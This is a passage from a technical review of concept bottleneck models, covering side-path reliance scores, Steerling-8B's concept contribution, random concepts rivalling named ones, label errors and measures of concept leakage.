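For 95% confidence, the right-hand side must be 0.05, which gives ε = √(ln 40 / (2n)). With 1,000 images, ε is √(3.689 / 2,000), or about 0.043. A measured score of 60% therefore has an interval of roughly 56% to 64%. The paper gives 58% to 62% for this example, but under its formula, a margin of 2 points requires about 4,600 images.

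### What the score adds to other measures

An older measure, the concept completeness score, compares how much information about the label the concepts contain with how much the concepts and the input contain together. Debot and Marra argue that it can be high for a model that ignores its concepts. In their example, the concepts of a linear hybrid CBM determine the label, but training has set every weight to zero except the one on a single unlabeled neuron, which computes the label. The completeness score is 1 because the neuron contains no information that the concepts lack. Yet a reader can learn from the weights only that the answer came from the neuron. If the side path were cut off, the model would give a constant answer, so its SIS would be low.

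For similar reasons, removing concept information from the side path does not solve the problem. The side path can still carry everything else that is relevant to the label, and the model can rely on it as much as before. The removal is also unnecessary, since a label predictor that ignores z relies only on concepts, whatever z contains. It can even harm the memory reasoner. If the concepts contain all the relevant information, a selector that cannot use any of it can only pick rules at random.

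The SIS has its own weakness, since the result depends on what replaces z. When z is a list of numbers and Debot and Marra have not trained a replacement, they use the average embedding in the training data. This average may not resemble the embedding of any real image, so some predictions may change because the label predictor receives an unfamiliar input. A low score can therefore overstate how much the model normally relies on the side path.

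### Scores of trained models

Debot and Marra tested both hybrid CBMs, the concept embedding model, the Deep Concept Reasoner and the memory reasoner on two tasks. On the CelebA photographs, the models predicted whether a person was male, young and attractive, using the dataset's other attributes as concepts, which do not determine these labels. In MNIST-Addition, the models had to add two handwritten digits shown in images. The concepts are the digits in the images, so they determine the sum.

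To guard against leakage, the researchers rounded the concept scores to 0 or 1 and prevented label errors from changing the encoder. A low SIS in these experiments therefore reflects use of the side path rather than information hidden in the concept scores.

After ordinary training, the most accurate models had low scores on both tasks. This is unsurprising for CelebA, because the concepts lack some of the information needed to predict the labels. But the opaque hybrid CBM and the concept embedding model also had low scores on digit addition, where they could have computed every sum from the concepts. Ordinary training rewards correct answers regardless of how the model reaches them, so providing a complete list of concepts and an expressive label predictor does not guarantee that the model will use those concepts.

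To change this, Debot and Marra add a penalty on the difference between the two modes. Training then maximizes

log p(y|c,x) + α · log p(c|x) − β · D,

where D measures how far the label probabilities with the side path are from those without it. The first term rewards accurate labels and the second accurate concepts, while β sets how strongly training discourages use of the side path. Models trained this way also learn the replacement p(z), so their label predictors are familiar with it. Part of their higher SIS may come from this familiarity.

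With the penalty, both models with opaque label predictors had high accuracy and a high SIS on digit addition, so they had in effect become CBMs. On CelebA, increasing β made the models less dependent on the side path but also less accurate.

Two existing ways to encourage the use of concepts had smaller effects on an opaque hybrid CBM. One switches off the side path for random training batches, and it raised the SIS only as far as it could without reducing accuracy. The other trains the concepts to predict the label by themselves and has the side path add a correction, which raised the SIS only slightly.

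On CelebA, the most accurate linear hybrid CBM trained with the penalty reached 84.75% accuracy, compared with 84.94% for the most accurate one trained without it. The penalty shifted many of the largest weights for "young" from unlabeled neurons to concepts such as gray hair, and considerably increased the concepts' share of the total weight.

The accuracy loss of 0.19 percentage points applies to the most accurate penalized model, and eliminating the side path could reduce accuracy further. The weights are also weaker evidence than the SIS. A neuron's contribution is its weight multiplied by its activation, and while these concept scores are 0 or 1, an unlabeled neuron can have any value. A small weight on an unlabeled neuron with a large activation may therefore matter more than a large weight on a concept.

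### Why a readable predictor can need the side path more

Even with the penalty, the linear models could not match the opaque ones on digit addition, because a weighted sum of the concepts cannot compute the label. The same limit applies to XOR, a label that applies when exactly one of two concepts is present. If the four combinations of concept values are equally common, a weighted sum is right for at most three of them. A linear model that uses a side path to get every case right therefore has an SIS of at most 75%. A neural network can compute XOR directly from the concepts, so it can get every case right with an SIS of 100%.

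Addition has the same obstacle. These models predict separately for each possible sum whether it is the answer. For the sum 4, a linear predictor must give the digit pairs (0, 4) and (1, 3) totals above its threshold, and the pairs (0, 3) and (1, 4) totals below it. But the two right pairs together use the same concepts as the two wrong pairs (0 and 1 as first digits, 3 and 4 as second digits), so their combined totals must be equal. The right pairs therefore cannot both be above the threshold while the wrong pairs are both below it.

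In the experiment, the linear hybrid CBM and the Deep Concept Reasoner were either accurate but dependent on the side path, or independent of it but inaccurate. A user who chose the linear model for its readable weights would get an accurate model whose weights mostly apply to unlabeled neurons. The opaque network's predictions would depend only on named concepts, but the user could not follow how it combined them.

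The memory reasoner should be able to avoid this choice. In bottleneck mode it applies all its rules at once and assigns the label if any of them is true, so rules such as "4 if the first digit is 1 and the second is 3" would solve the task. It did not learn such rules in these experiments, though it had learned correct rules for addition in earlier work with a selector that received only the concept scores.

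Debot and Marra then gave the model rules from a decision tree trained on the true concepts and let it learn three more for each label. This version scored close to 100% on both accuracy and SIS. The model's readable rules were therefore expressive enough, but they were hard to learn.

### Language models with named concepts

A side path is harder to avoid in a language model that writes text, because no manageable list of concepts determines the next word. Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues (2024), in *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models*, built models for both classifying and generating text. Their classifiers, which have between 208 and 476 concepts and no side path, roughly match the accuracy of ordinary networks. Part of this accuracy comes from information about the label that training puts into the concepts. The researchers wrote each concept for a particular class and set its target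 score to zero on texts from every other class.

For generation, Sun and colleagues added a layer of unlabeled neurons beside the named ones. A final linear layer uses both to score each possible next token, which is a word or piece of a word. In a model trained on news, the named neurons stand for broad categories such as world, sport, business and technology. The researchers warn that the final layer may rely so heavily on the unlabeled neurons that the named ones become irrelevant to the text.

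The proposed countermeasure is adversarial training. A small classifier learns to predict the category from the unlabeled neurons, while those neurons learn to make its predictions uniform across the categories. If this succeeds, a linear classifier can no longer recover the category from the unlabeled neurons, and the model has to rely more on the named neurons for that information.

To test the named neurons' influence, the researchers set one to 100 and the others to 0, generated text without a prompt, and used a separate classifier to check whether the text belonged to the chosen category. If the neurons had no effect, the average success rate across n categories would be 1/n.

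| Training texts | Categories | Rate with no effect | Without adversarial training | With adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST2 (film reviews) | 2 | 50% | 57% | 82% |
| Yelp (business reviews) | 2 | 50% | 69% | 95% |
| AG News (news) | 4 | 25% | 52% | 85% |
| DBpedia (encyclopedia entries) | 14 | 7% | 21% | 76% |

Sun and colleagues describe the results without adversarial training as close to random generation. That fits the film reviews, but for news and encyclopedia entries the neurons steered the text successfully two or three times as often as they would have by chance. Even so, they had far less influence on the output than their accuracy in detecting concepts would suggest. On DBpedia, adversarial training raised their success in steering the text from 21% to 76%, while their accuracy in identifying its category barely changed, from 99.3% to 99.2%.

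This experiment measures how much the named neurons influence the output when they are set to high values, not how much they contribute in ordinary text. Their contribution is probably small for most words, because the four news categories cannot determine grammar, names or facts. Adversarial training does not change that, since it removes only category information from the unlabeled neurons.

### How much of Steerling-8B's output comes from concepts

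Guide Labs, a company that builds interpretable language models, released a figure for this share with Steerling-8B, its model with over 33,000 named concepts. Before the release, *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* (Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo, 2025) described a design that rebuilds the network's last hidden state, the list of numbers from which it predicts the next token, as a sum of two parts. One part comes from the named concepts and the other from a larger set of concepts that the model learns without labels. The paper's claim that "every prediction must go through concepts" was true only if the unlabeled concepts counted.

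The released model adds a third part. Guide Labs' *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, the technical report on Steerling-8B, gives the sum as

h̄ = k̂ + û + ε, with ε = h − k̂ − û.

Here h is the original hidden state, k̂ is the part from 33,732 named concepts, û is the part from 101,196 unlabeled or "discovered" concepts, and ε is the residual. Substituting the second equation into the first gives h̄ = h, so the concepts don't limit what the model can compute when the residual is present. Training determines how much each part contributes. To encourage the model to use the concepts, the developers train û to match whatever the named concepts leave over, and they randomly drop the residual.

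Because the final layer is linear, each part makes an exact contribution to a token's score. The developers define the concept contribution as

(|K| + |U|) / (|K| + |U| + |E|),

where K, U and E are the contributions of the named concepts, the discovered concepts and the residual. They average this fraction over predictions on text held out from training. At the release in February 2026, Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026) put the figure at over 84%. The later technical report gives 85.1% after the main training run and 87.6% after a further stage, in which the developers dropped the residual more often.

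The named concepts' own share must be smaller, because the numerator includes the discovered ones. The absolute values create a further difficulty, as two invented tokens illustrate:

| | Named (K) | Discovered (U) | Residual (E) | Token's score | Concept contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token A | +2 | +6 | +1 | +9 | 8/9 = 89% |
| Token B | +5 | −5 | +1 | +1 | 10/11 = 91% |

For token A, the named concepts supply 2 of the 9 points, or 22%. For token B, the named and discovered concepts cancel, so the net score equals the residual, yet the concept contribution is higher than for token A. A figure of 87.6% is therefore compatible with a wide range of roles for the named concepts.

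After training, people can sometimes work out what a discovered concept responds to. Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* (2026) gives examples such as British spelling, typos, and the word "you" across six languages. These interpretations may be right, but researchers reach them by studying the trained model, as they would with an ordinary network. In Debot and Marra's general model, both the discovered concepts and the residual belong to z, because training does not tie either to a meaning people chose.

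Guide Labs also removed the residual from the trained model and found only a small effect on several benchmarks. This resembles the SIS test, with the advantage that the model had already run without the residual during training. However, it compares accuracy rather than individual predictions, so it can miss changes that offset each other. It also leaves the discovered concepts in place, while an SIS for the named concepts would require cutting off both the residual and the discovered concepts.

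Training a model without any residual had a larger effect. When Guide Labs compared smaller models, with about 1 billion parameters, the version without a residual predicted text considerably worse. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing the right continuation of a passage from four options, it scored about 31%, compared with 36% with a residual. Its concept contribution was 100% only because the formula had no residual to count. The developers kept the residual to avoid the loss in performance.

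A high contribution did not guarantee control either. Near the end of the main training run, the developers at Guide Labs tried to steer the model towards 72 randomly chosen concepts by adding each concept's embedding to the hidden states. A language model rated the concept's presence in the resulting text at an average of 1.07 on a scale from 0 to 2, compared with 0.91 when they named the concept in the prompt instead. But roughly a third of the concepts never became active at any steering strength, which they link to the concepts' rarity and to the lack of steering in training. After they included steering in the next training stage, the average rating rose to 1.25.

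## Can meaningless concept scores support accurate predictions?

Scores for irrelevant concepts, and even meaningless scores, can be enough to predict the label, because the label predictor can use any information in a soft score, whether or not it concerns the named concept. This can happen even in a model without a side path, where no selector or unlabeled neuron can carry the answer past the concept scores.

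### Parity from two absent digits

Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) gave an early demonstration in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, using handwritten digits from MNIST. Their CBM classified digits as even or odd using only two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5". They removed every 4 and 5 from the training and test images and kept equal numbers of even and odd digits. The true value of both concepts was then "no" for every image, so a label predictor given these values could only guess, with 50% accuracy.

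With sequential training, a label predictor that received the soft scores classified 69% of the test digits correctly.

This was possible because the scores varied from image to image even though the right answer did not. A soft score depends on how far an image lies from the encoder's boundary between "4" and "not 4", so it partly reflects where the image lies relative to the others. Both scores were correlated (−0.72 and −0.67) with position along the direction in which the images vary most, and that position alone predicts parity with 86% accuracy. Joint training cannot explain the result, since the encoder never received a parity label.

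The amount of extra information in the scores depends on details of the encoder. Mahinpei and colleagues also made an artificial dataset in which the true concepts predicted the label with 74.5% accuracy. A label predictor that used the encoder's raw outputs reached 95.9%. When the encoder first squeezed its outputs into the range from 0 to 1, the predictor reached 89.5%. Both tests used the same concepts and data, so the difference can't be used to measure how relevant the concepts are.

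### Random concepts and hard scores

In a further experiment, Mahinpei and colleagues used meaningless concepts with images of the digits 0, 1, 6 and 7. For each concept, they drew a random weight for every pixel and counted the concept as present if the weighted sum of the pixels fell below a random threshold. They then predicted each digit's parity from either the concepts' yes-or-no values or an encoder's soft scores for them. The table gives the average accuracy over ten runs.

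| Random concepts | Hard values | Soft scores |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.8% | 59.2% |
| 2 | 65.3% | 71.6% |
| 5 | 72.2% | 80.6% |
| 10 | 73.3% | 82.7% |
| 50 | 78.2% | 89.7% |
| 100 | 78.3% | 92.4% |

A similar network reached 99% from the pixels themselves. The soft scores were better than the hard values in every row, but the hard values also carried unintended information. So even with rounded scores, high accuracy does not show that the concepts are meaningful. The unintended information is not leakage in the strict sense, because a yes-or-no value contains only what the random concept contains. The hard values might have done even better with more varied concepts. All the random weights were between 0 and 1, so each concept largely measured the total brightness of the image.

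Rounding concept scores to 0 or 1 does little to limit the label information they can carry. Eight rounded scores can form 2⁸ = 256 patterns, enough to give each of the 200 species in CUB its own code. A linear label predictor can identify the species from its code by giving each species one point for every score that matches. The right species then gets eight points and every other species gets at most seven.

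If 8 of the usual 112 CUB scores carried such a code and matched the true concepts half the time, and the rest were perfect, the average concept error would be only about 3.6%. Joint training rewards an encoder for learning a code like this, but training without species labels does not.

### From random words to a theorem

The problem became more pressing when researchers began to generate concepts automatically. In *Language in a Bottle*, Yang, Panagopoulou and colleagues (2022) had the language model GPT-3 describe each class in short phrases, which served as concepts. They scored each phrase against an image using CLIP, a network that represents images and text as lists of numbers of the same length. The score is the dot product of the phrase's list and the image's list, calculated by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results.

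With full training data, this model averaged 85.7% accuracy on 11 datasets, compared with 87.4% for a linear classifier applied directly to CLIP's image representation. Yang and colleagues took the small gap as evidence that interpretable models can compete with opaque ones.

However, Yan, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Concise and Descriptive Attributes for Visual Recognition*, found that the content of the phrases hardly mattered when there were enough of them. They replaced GPT-3's descriptions of birds with random phrases of one to five English words. With 512 phrases, the random ones classified CUB photographs as accurately as the descriptions. Halving the number to 256 made little difference, but with 64 phrases the random ones became much less accurate.

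They conjectured that CLIP represents random phrases as vectors pointing in nearly perpendicular directions, so an image's scores on 512 of them preserve all the information in its 512-number representation. Phrases such as "red wings" and "yellow wings" point in similar directions, and scores on them preserve less. These phrases did worse than random ones when many were used, but better when few were used and relevance to birds mattered more.

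Srivastava, Yan and Weng (2024) turned this observation into a theorem in *VLG-CBM*. Let a be the network's representation of an image, a list of d numbers. The k concept scores are Ra, where R is a table with k rows and d columns of random numbers drawn from a normal distribution. A linear classifier on the representation computes w·a + b for each class, and the theorem addresses how closely a weighted sum of the random scores can match that value.

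1. With weights v, the weighted sum of the scores is v·(Ra), which equals (Rᵀv)·a. It is therefore also a linear classifier on the representation, and its weights Rᵀv are a mixture of the rows of R.
2. Apart from a constant, which the label predictor can adjust, the two classifiers differ by (w − Rᵀv)·a. If the representation is isotropic, meaning that it varies equally in every direction, and its variance in each direction is 1, the average squared difference is ‖w − Rᵀv‖².
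3. All possible mixtures of the k rows form a k-dimensional subspace. The best mixture is the point in it closest to w, and the remaining error is the part of w perpendicular to the subspace.
4. Random rows favor no direction. If one divides the space into d perpendicular directions, k of them inside the subspace, each contains on average 1/d of the squared length of w. The d − k directions outside the subspace make up the error.

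The expected error is therefore

E(k) = ‖w‖²(1 − k/d) for k < d, and 0 for k ≥ d.

Since ‖w‖² is also the variance of the original classifier's output, k random scores leave a fraction 1 − k/d of that variance unexplained. If d is 512, then 64 random scores leave 87.5% unexplained, 256 leave 50%, and 512 leave none. When the representation is not isotropic, the theorem instead gives an upper limit of λ‖w‖²(1 − k/d), where λ is the largest variance in any direction.

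A case with d = 2 shows how the match becomes exact. Suppose that a network represents a room by two numbers, a₁ and a₂, and that a₁ alone determines how strongly it predicts "living room". Two arbitrary scores carry the names of irrelevant concepts:

- "Feathers" = a₁ + 2a₂
- "Beak" = 3a₁ − a₂

A label predictor can recover a₁ as (feathers + 2 × beak)/7. For a room with a₁ = 7 and a₂ = 1, the scores are 9 and 20, and the formula gives (9 + 40)/7 = 7. The model would predict "living room" exactly as well as the original network, but its explanation would consist of scores for feathers and beak.

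An ordinary CBM with soft scores can thus have a weaker form of the property that Debot and colleagues proved for the memory reasoner. With enough scores, it can match any linear classifier on the network's representation, whatever its concepts are. It cannot match every function of the image this way, but a trained network's representation usually separates the classes well already, so a linear classifier is often enough.

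### Limiting the concepts per class

Because the error falls as the number of scores grows, Srivastava and colleagues propose limiting how many scores each class may use. Their measure, the number of effective concepts (NEC), is the average number of nonzero weights per class in the label predictor. They train the predictor with a penalty on nonzero weights and usually aim for an NEC of 5.

This limit helps readers because explanations often list only the five most important concepts. When the researchers deleted all but the five largest weights for each class, between 49% and 98% of predictions on CUB changed in three earlier models without the limit, compared with 0.12% in their own model, VLG-CBM.

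The limit also makes random scores less useful, but the size of the effect varies widely. The table compares VLG-CBM with a random, untrained concept layer, both at an NEC of 5.

| Dataset | Network supplying the representation | Random scores | VLG-CBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (10 kinds of object) | CLIP | 67.6% | 88.6% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 kinds of object) | CLIP | 29.5% | 65.7% |
| CUB | CLIP | 25.4% | 60.4% |
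| CUB | Network trained on CUB | 68.9% | 75.8% |

In the last row, random scores came within seven percentage points of VLG-CBM. They also beat an earlier model with named concepts, which reached 53.5%. The network had already learned to distinguish the species, so the concepts needed to add little. The limit also applies to each class separately, so training can choose the most useful 5 of the 512 random scores for one species and a different 5 for the next.

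VLG-CBM's concept labels have a further weakness. A language model lists concepts for each class, and an object detector, Grounding DINO, then looks for them only in images of that class. The concept labels are therefore negative for images of all other classes. De Santis, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations*, point out that learning a concept from such labels is nearly equivalent to learning the class. The same applies to the concept targets in Sun and colleagues' text classifiers.

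De Santis and colleagues tested this by replacing all the concept names with random phrases such as "bird pizza". On CUB, VLG-CBM still came close to the accuracy of the unrestricted network, using only one or two concepts per prediction. Limiting the number of concepts can't ensure that their scores are meaningful when a single score can identify a class.

When the researchers had the detector look for every concept in every image, accuracy fell for both real and random names. With about five concepts contributing to each prediction, the real names gave 69.1%, almost the same as the 68.9% for random scores in the table, although the two papers count concepts differently. The concept scores were poor. An image that had a concept, according to the detector's own labels, scored higher for that concept than an image that lacked it in only 62% of cases on average, where guessing would give 50%.

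De Santis and colleagues' own model takes its concepts from patterns the network has already learned, and a language model names and labels them. With about five concepts per prediction, it reached 73.7% accuracy, clearly more than the same method with random names. With ten or more, that advantage largely disappeared. A strict limit on the number of concepts therefore makes accuracy more informative, provided the concept labels do not reveal the class. It does not remove leakage, because random names still produced accuracy far above chance under a strict limit.

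### Recovering the whole representation

The theorem can make random scores look less useful than they are. Under the isotropic formula, 256 scores leave half of each classifier's output unexplained, yet Yan and colleagues lost little accuracy when they used 256 random phrases. One reason is that a classifier's output can contain large errors and still rank the right class first. Another is that real representations are far from isotropic, because trained networks tend to use only a small part of the available space.

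Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026), in *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, show what follows in the simplest case. Suppose that the representation a has d numbers but always lies in an m-dimensional subspace, as points on a tabletop lie in a plane within three-dimensional space. Then a = Ut, where t is a list of m coordinates and U is a fixed table that converts them into the d numbers. The concept scores are

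c = σ(Ra),

where R is again random and σ is a function that can be undone, such as one that squeezes each number into a fixed range.

A label predictor can recover the representation in three steps. It undoes σ, which gives Ra, or RUt. This is a system of k equations in the m unknown coordinates t, and if k is at least m, it has a unique solution with probability 1. Multiplying the solution by U then gives back the original representation:

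a = U(RU)⁺σ⁻¹(c).

Here σ⁻¹ undoes σ, and (RU)⁺, the pseudoinverse of RU, is the table of numbers that solves the equations. The label predictor can apply the original classifier to a and reproduce all its predictions exactly. It needs only m scores, not d. If a representation of 512 numbers had only 20 underlying coordinates, 20 random scores would be enough.

Real representations are more likely to lie near a curved surface than in a flat subspace. For curved surfaces, Schmalwasser and colleagues use an existing version of the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, which shows that enough random scores approximately preserve the distances between all points on the surface. The required number grows in proportion to m but only with the logarithm of d, and it is larger for more sharply curved surfaces. A linear label predictor may no longer be sufficient, but a flexible one can still recover the information.

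Their experimental results are consistent with this account. On CIFAR-100, as the number of random scores increased, a linear decoder reconstructed the representation more accurately, and the label predictor approached the accuracy of the network without a bottleneck. Models with named concepts did only marginally better than models with the same number of random scores, whether the concepts came from an annotated image collection, a knowledge base or GPT-3. Results were similar on CUB and CIFAR-10.

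### The Elements experiment

Named scores could be meaningful even if they predict about as accurately as random scores, because a model could have good concepts and gain no accuracy from them. To examine the concepts directly, Schmalwasser and colleagues used Elements, a dataset of artificial images whose true concepts are known. Each object has a shape, a color and a texture, and the task is to identify which of 36 kinds of object, such as a red striped square, an image shows.

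The researchers trained concept encoders in several ways and combined each with two label predictors. One was trained on the encoder's scores, as in sequential training. The other applied the true rule connecting concepts to classes, so it could predict accurately only if each score measured the concept it was named after.

| How the encoder learned its concepts | Concept accuracy | Accuracy of trained predictor | Accuracy of true rule |
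|---|---|---|---|
| Correct labels, images from the task | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Correct labels, several objects that all have the concept | 70% | 100% | 99% |
| Correct labels, several objects of which at least one has the concept | 89% | 100% | 85% |
| Correct labels, images of a very different kind | 77% | 100% | 21% |
| Task images, 25% of labels randomly wrong | 98% | 100% | 98% |
| Task images, labels from CLIP | 56% | 99% | 54% |
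| Task images, labels from DINOv3 (another vision model) | 58% | 100% | 78% |
| Task images, labels from Grounding DINO | 85% | 100% | 4% |

The trained predictor was almost perfect in every row, so its accuracy didn't show which encoders had learned their concepts. With the very different images, which included abstract patterns, the true rule was right 21% of the time. With Grounding DINO's labels it was right 4% of the time, barely above the 2.8% expected from guessing. In both cases the scores still contained enough information to distinguish all 36 objects, and the trained predictor had learned to map them to the correct answers regardless of what they meant.

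Average concept accuracy was not a reliable guide either. Grounding DINO's labels led to 85% concept accuracy and the worst result with the true rule. Any single object lacks most of the listed shapes, colors and textures, so an encoder can be right about most concepts by giving low scores and still miss the few that identify the object. The opposite happened in the second row. Many scores were probably on the wrong side of the threshold but still ranked the concepts in the right order.

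The encoder trained on very different images failed even though its labels were correct and it was 98% accurate on images like its training images. A score for "striped" learned from one kind of picture may respond to something else in another. Schmalwasser and colleagues estimate this risk by training a classifier to use the images' representations to tell the two sets apart. If the classifier's error rate is ε, their measure of mismatch is 2(1 − 2ε), which is 0 when the classifier can only guess and 2 when it is always right.

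This measure's correlation with how much worse the encoder did on the new images was above 0.9 on Elements and above 0.85 on CUB. A designer can compute the measure without concept labels for the task.

Wrong concepts and leakage are separate problems. In the first row of the table, every concept was correct, but a formal leakage measure indicated that the trained predictor was using extra information in the scores.

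### Random and systematic label errors

One of the more surprising results in the table is that random labeling errors did almost no harm. Suppose each yes-or-no label has a 25% chance of being wrong. Then 75% of images with a boat are labeled "boat", as are 25% of images without one. The best prediction the encoder can learn is therefore 0.75 if there is a boat and 0.25 if there is not. These scores are less extreme than they should be, but they remain on the right side of 0.5.

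Systematic errors have a different effect. Suppose that 40 of 100 photographs show water, 20 of those also show a boat, and an automatic labeler marks "boat" whenever it finds water. An encoder that detects water matches all 100 labels but is wrong about boats in 20 photographs. An encoder that detects boats correctly would match only 80 labels, so training favors the water detector, and adding more photographs of the same kind would only reinforce the error.

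Schmalwasser and colleagues derive a general condition for encoders that compute each score from a weighted sum of the representation. With the usual training objectives, an image pulls the weights in proportion to

(predicted score − label) × a.

At the end of training these pulls average out to zero for the labels the encoder received. If one now substitutes the true labels, the average pull is proportional to the average of

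(given label − true label) × a.

The encoder is therefore also the best one for the true labels if this average is zero. That happens when the labels are correct or when their errors are unrelated to the representation. The boat labels don't meet this condition because their errors occur only in photographs with water.

Randomly flipped labels do not strictly satisfy the condition, although the paper presents them as a case that does. A flip can only turn "yes" into "no" when a concept is present and "no" into "yes" when it is absent, so the errors are related to the concept. The errors are harmless because they move the scores closer together without changing their order, as in the example with 0.75 and 0.25.

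The researchers also propose ranking automatic labelers by the average correlation between their errors and the representation, where lower is better. On Elements, Grounding DINO had the lowest value (0.142), followed by CLIP (0.152) and DINOv3 (0.155), so they name Grounding DINO as the preferred labeler by this criterion. But the accuracy of the true rule was 4% with Grounding DINO, 54% with CLIP and 78% with DINOv3, which reverses the ranking. The training methods also differed, so this is not a clean test of the labelers, but a low average correlation evidently does not guarantee usable concepts.

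Grounding DINO may have failed on Elements partly because the images are artificial and it learned from natural photographs. But automatic labels for photographs also have many errors. Srivastava and colleagues compared the detector's labels for CUB with the human labels and found that it detected 97% of the concepts present, but that about 28% of its detections were wrong. De Santis and colleagues tested the language model GPT-4.1 on 293 CUB concepts. It agreed with the human labels 69.5% of the time when it labeled 25 images at once with examples for reference, and 74.0% when it labeled them one by one. Some of these disagreements are probably due to errors in the human labels, which are also unreliable.

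The lists of concepts can also be at fault. De Santis and colleagues found that language models had proposed "warm to the touch" and "medical report" as concepts for photographs of skin lesions. An encoder cannot detect warmth in a photograph, but it will still produce a score with that name, and a label predictor can use whatever information the score contains.

Srivastava and colleagues argue that the detector's false detections have little effect, citing VLG-CBM's high accuracy as part of the evidence. The Elements results show why accuracy doesn't support this claim, since the trained predictor was right every time even though the true rule could identify almost nothing from the same scores. More relevantly, Srivastava and colleagues also inspected the highest-scoring photographs for several concepts and found that they did show the concept, but this checks only the top of each score's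 range.

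## How is extra information in concept scores measured, and can training remove it?

To find out whether a score holds more than its concept does, researchers compare how much information the two contain about something else. Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, distinguish extra information about the label from extra information about other concepts. Let Cᵢ be the true value of concept i, Ĉᵢ the model's score for it, and Y the label. The score has task leakage if

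I(Ĉᵢ;Y) > I(Cᵢ;Y),

and it has inter-concept leakage if, for some other concept j,

I(Ĉᵢ;Cⱼ) > I(Cᵢ;Cⱼ).

Such an excess proves leakage because of the data-processing inequality. If a score depended only on its concept and random noise, it would be connected to the label only through the concept. The inequality implies that the score could then carry no more information about the label than the concept does, so I(Ĉᵢ;Y) could not exceed I(Cᵢ;Y). If it does, the score must depend on something else in the image. The same argument applies to information about another concept.

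The simplest case is a concept that is absent from every image, as in the parity experiment without 4s and 5s. Suppose half the digits are odd, and the encoder scores every odd digit 0.1 and every even digit 0.2. The true concept is always "no", so it holds no information about parity, but the soft score reveals the parity of every digit, which is 1 bit. Rounding removes that bit by turning every score into 0.

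*Towards Learning to Explain with Concept Bottleneck Models* (Lockhart, Marchesotti and colleagues, 2022) used artificial data in which the concept was absent from every example. A classifier identified the label correctly 98.1% of the time from the soft concept scores and 47.4% from the rounded ones, where guessing would give 50%.

Leakage can also occur when the concepts fully determine the label. In one of Parisini and colleagues' examples, the label applies if at least one of two concepts is present. If the concepts are independent and each is present half the time, the label has 0.81 bits of uncertainty, and knowing the first concept removes 0.31 bits. If the encoder instead made the first score a copy of the label, knowing that score would remove all 0.81 bits. The score would also contain 0.31 bits of information about the second concept, while the first concept contains none. When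 Parisini and colleagues trained a model with a very small λ, the weight on concept errors, its first score came to resemble the label more than the concept.

The test can detect extra information in a score, but it can't confirm that the score represents its concept. A "bed" score that ignored beds and responded to windows would show no excess if it happened to hold exactly as much information about the room type as the true concept.

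The definition also counts an encoder's genuine uncertainty about a concept as leakage. In another of Lockhart and colleagues' datasets, the concept was impossible to determine for examples with one label and easy to determine for the rest. Rounded scores gave 51.9% accuracy. When the researchers ran the encoder repeatedly with random neurons switched off and averaged its yes-or-no answers, accuracy rose to 95.2%. They describe such averaged scores as free of leaked information. But the scores predict the label because the encoder's uncertainty depends on the label, and the concept does not contain that information.

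### Three ways to measure leakage

Parisini and colleagues turn the two comparisons into scores between 0 and 1. The concepts-task leakage (CTL) of concept i is

CTLᵢ = max(0, [I(Ĉᵢ;Y) − I(Cᵢ;Y)] / H(Y)).

The interconcept leakage (ICL) of a pair of concepts is

ICLᵢⱼ = max(0, I(Ĉᵢ;Ĉⱼ)/√(H(Ĉᵢ)H(Ĉⱼ)) − I(Cᵢ;Cⱼ)/√(H(Cᵢ)H(Cⱼ))).

A model's CTL is an average over its concepts, and its ICL is an average over pairs of concepts. The researchers estimate the information from the distances between neighboring data points. ICL compares two scores with each other, not a score with the true value of another concept, so two scores that both respond to a photograph's brightness could raise the ICL even if neither holds information about the other's concept.

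Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, consider all the scores together. They estimate how much the scores reveal about the label to someone who already knows every true concept:

I(Y;Ĉ|C) = H(Y|C) − H(Y|Ĉ,C).

One way to measure leakage, the extra information about the label in concept scores, is to train one classifier to predict the label from the true concepts and another to predict it from both the concepts and the scores. The estimated leakage is the first classifier's average log loss minus the second's. Each loss tends to overstate how much uncertainty about the label remains, and if the second overstates it more, the estimate can be negative.

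Makonnen and colleagues tested the measure on artificial data, varying the amount of leakage in 30 steps. The estimates changed in the same direction as the leakage in nearly every setup, most reliably with XGBoost, a method that combines many decision trees. Estimates from random forests, another tree-based method, were often negative and barely changed as the leakage varied. The tests establish that the measure can rank models by leakage, but not that its values in bits are accurate.

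Ragkousis and Parbhoo (2024), in *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models*, approximate the same quantity and show where the leakage occurs. They train a decision tree on the true concepts. Its yes-or-no questions sort the examples into groups that further questions about the concepts cannot usefully divide. They then try to divide each group with a second tree, using the soft scores of the concepts on the path to that group. If this succeeds, the leakage is the resulting reduction in uncertainty about the label.

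In a test with the digits 6, 8 and 9 and concepts for their length, thickness and width, the second tree could divide 3 of 15 groups. The largest leak came from the score for "large length", which supplied 0.230 bits of extra information in one group and raised accuracy there from 44.9% to 57.7%. With scores from a jointly trained encoder, the leak in the same group was 0.968 bits and accuracy was 80.7%.

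Individual leaks are also visible in the tree. In CUB with only 45 concepts, red-bellied and red-headed woodpeckers were in the same group, and the second tree separated them by whether the score for a solid breast pattern was above 70%.

The three measures can disagree completely. The table compares them on the two examples above and on a third, in which two scores encode a digit's parity. In the third example, both concepts are absent from every image, and each score is 0.1 or 0.2 equally often. The two scores are the same for odd digits and different for even ones, so parity can be determined only from both scores together.

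| Example | CTL of the first score | I(Y;Ĉ\|C) | Tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absent concept whose score reveals parity | 1 | 1 bit | 0 |
| Label applies if either concept is present, and the first score copies the label | 0.62 | 0 | 0 |
| Two absent concepts whose scores reveal parity only together | 0 | 1 bit | 0 |

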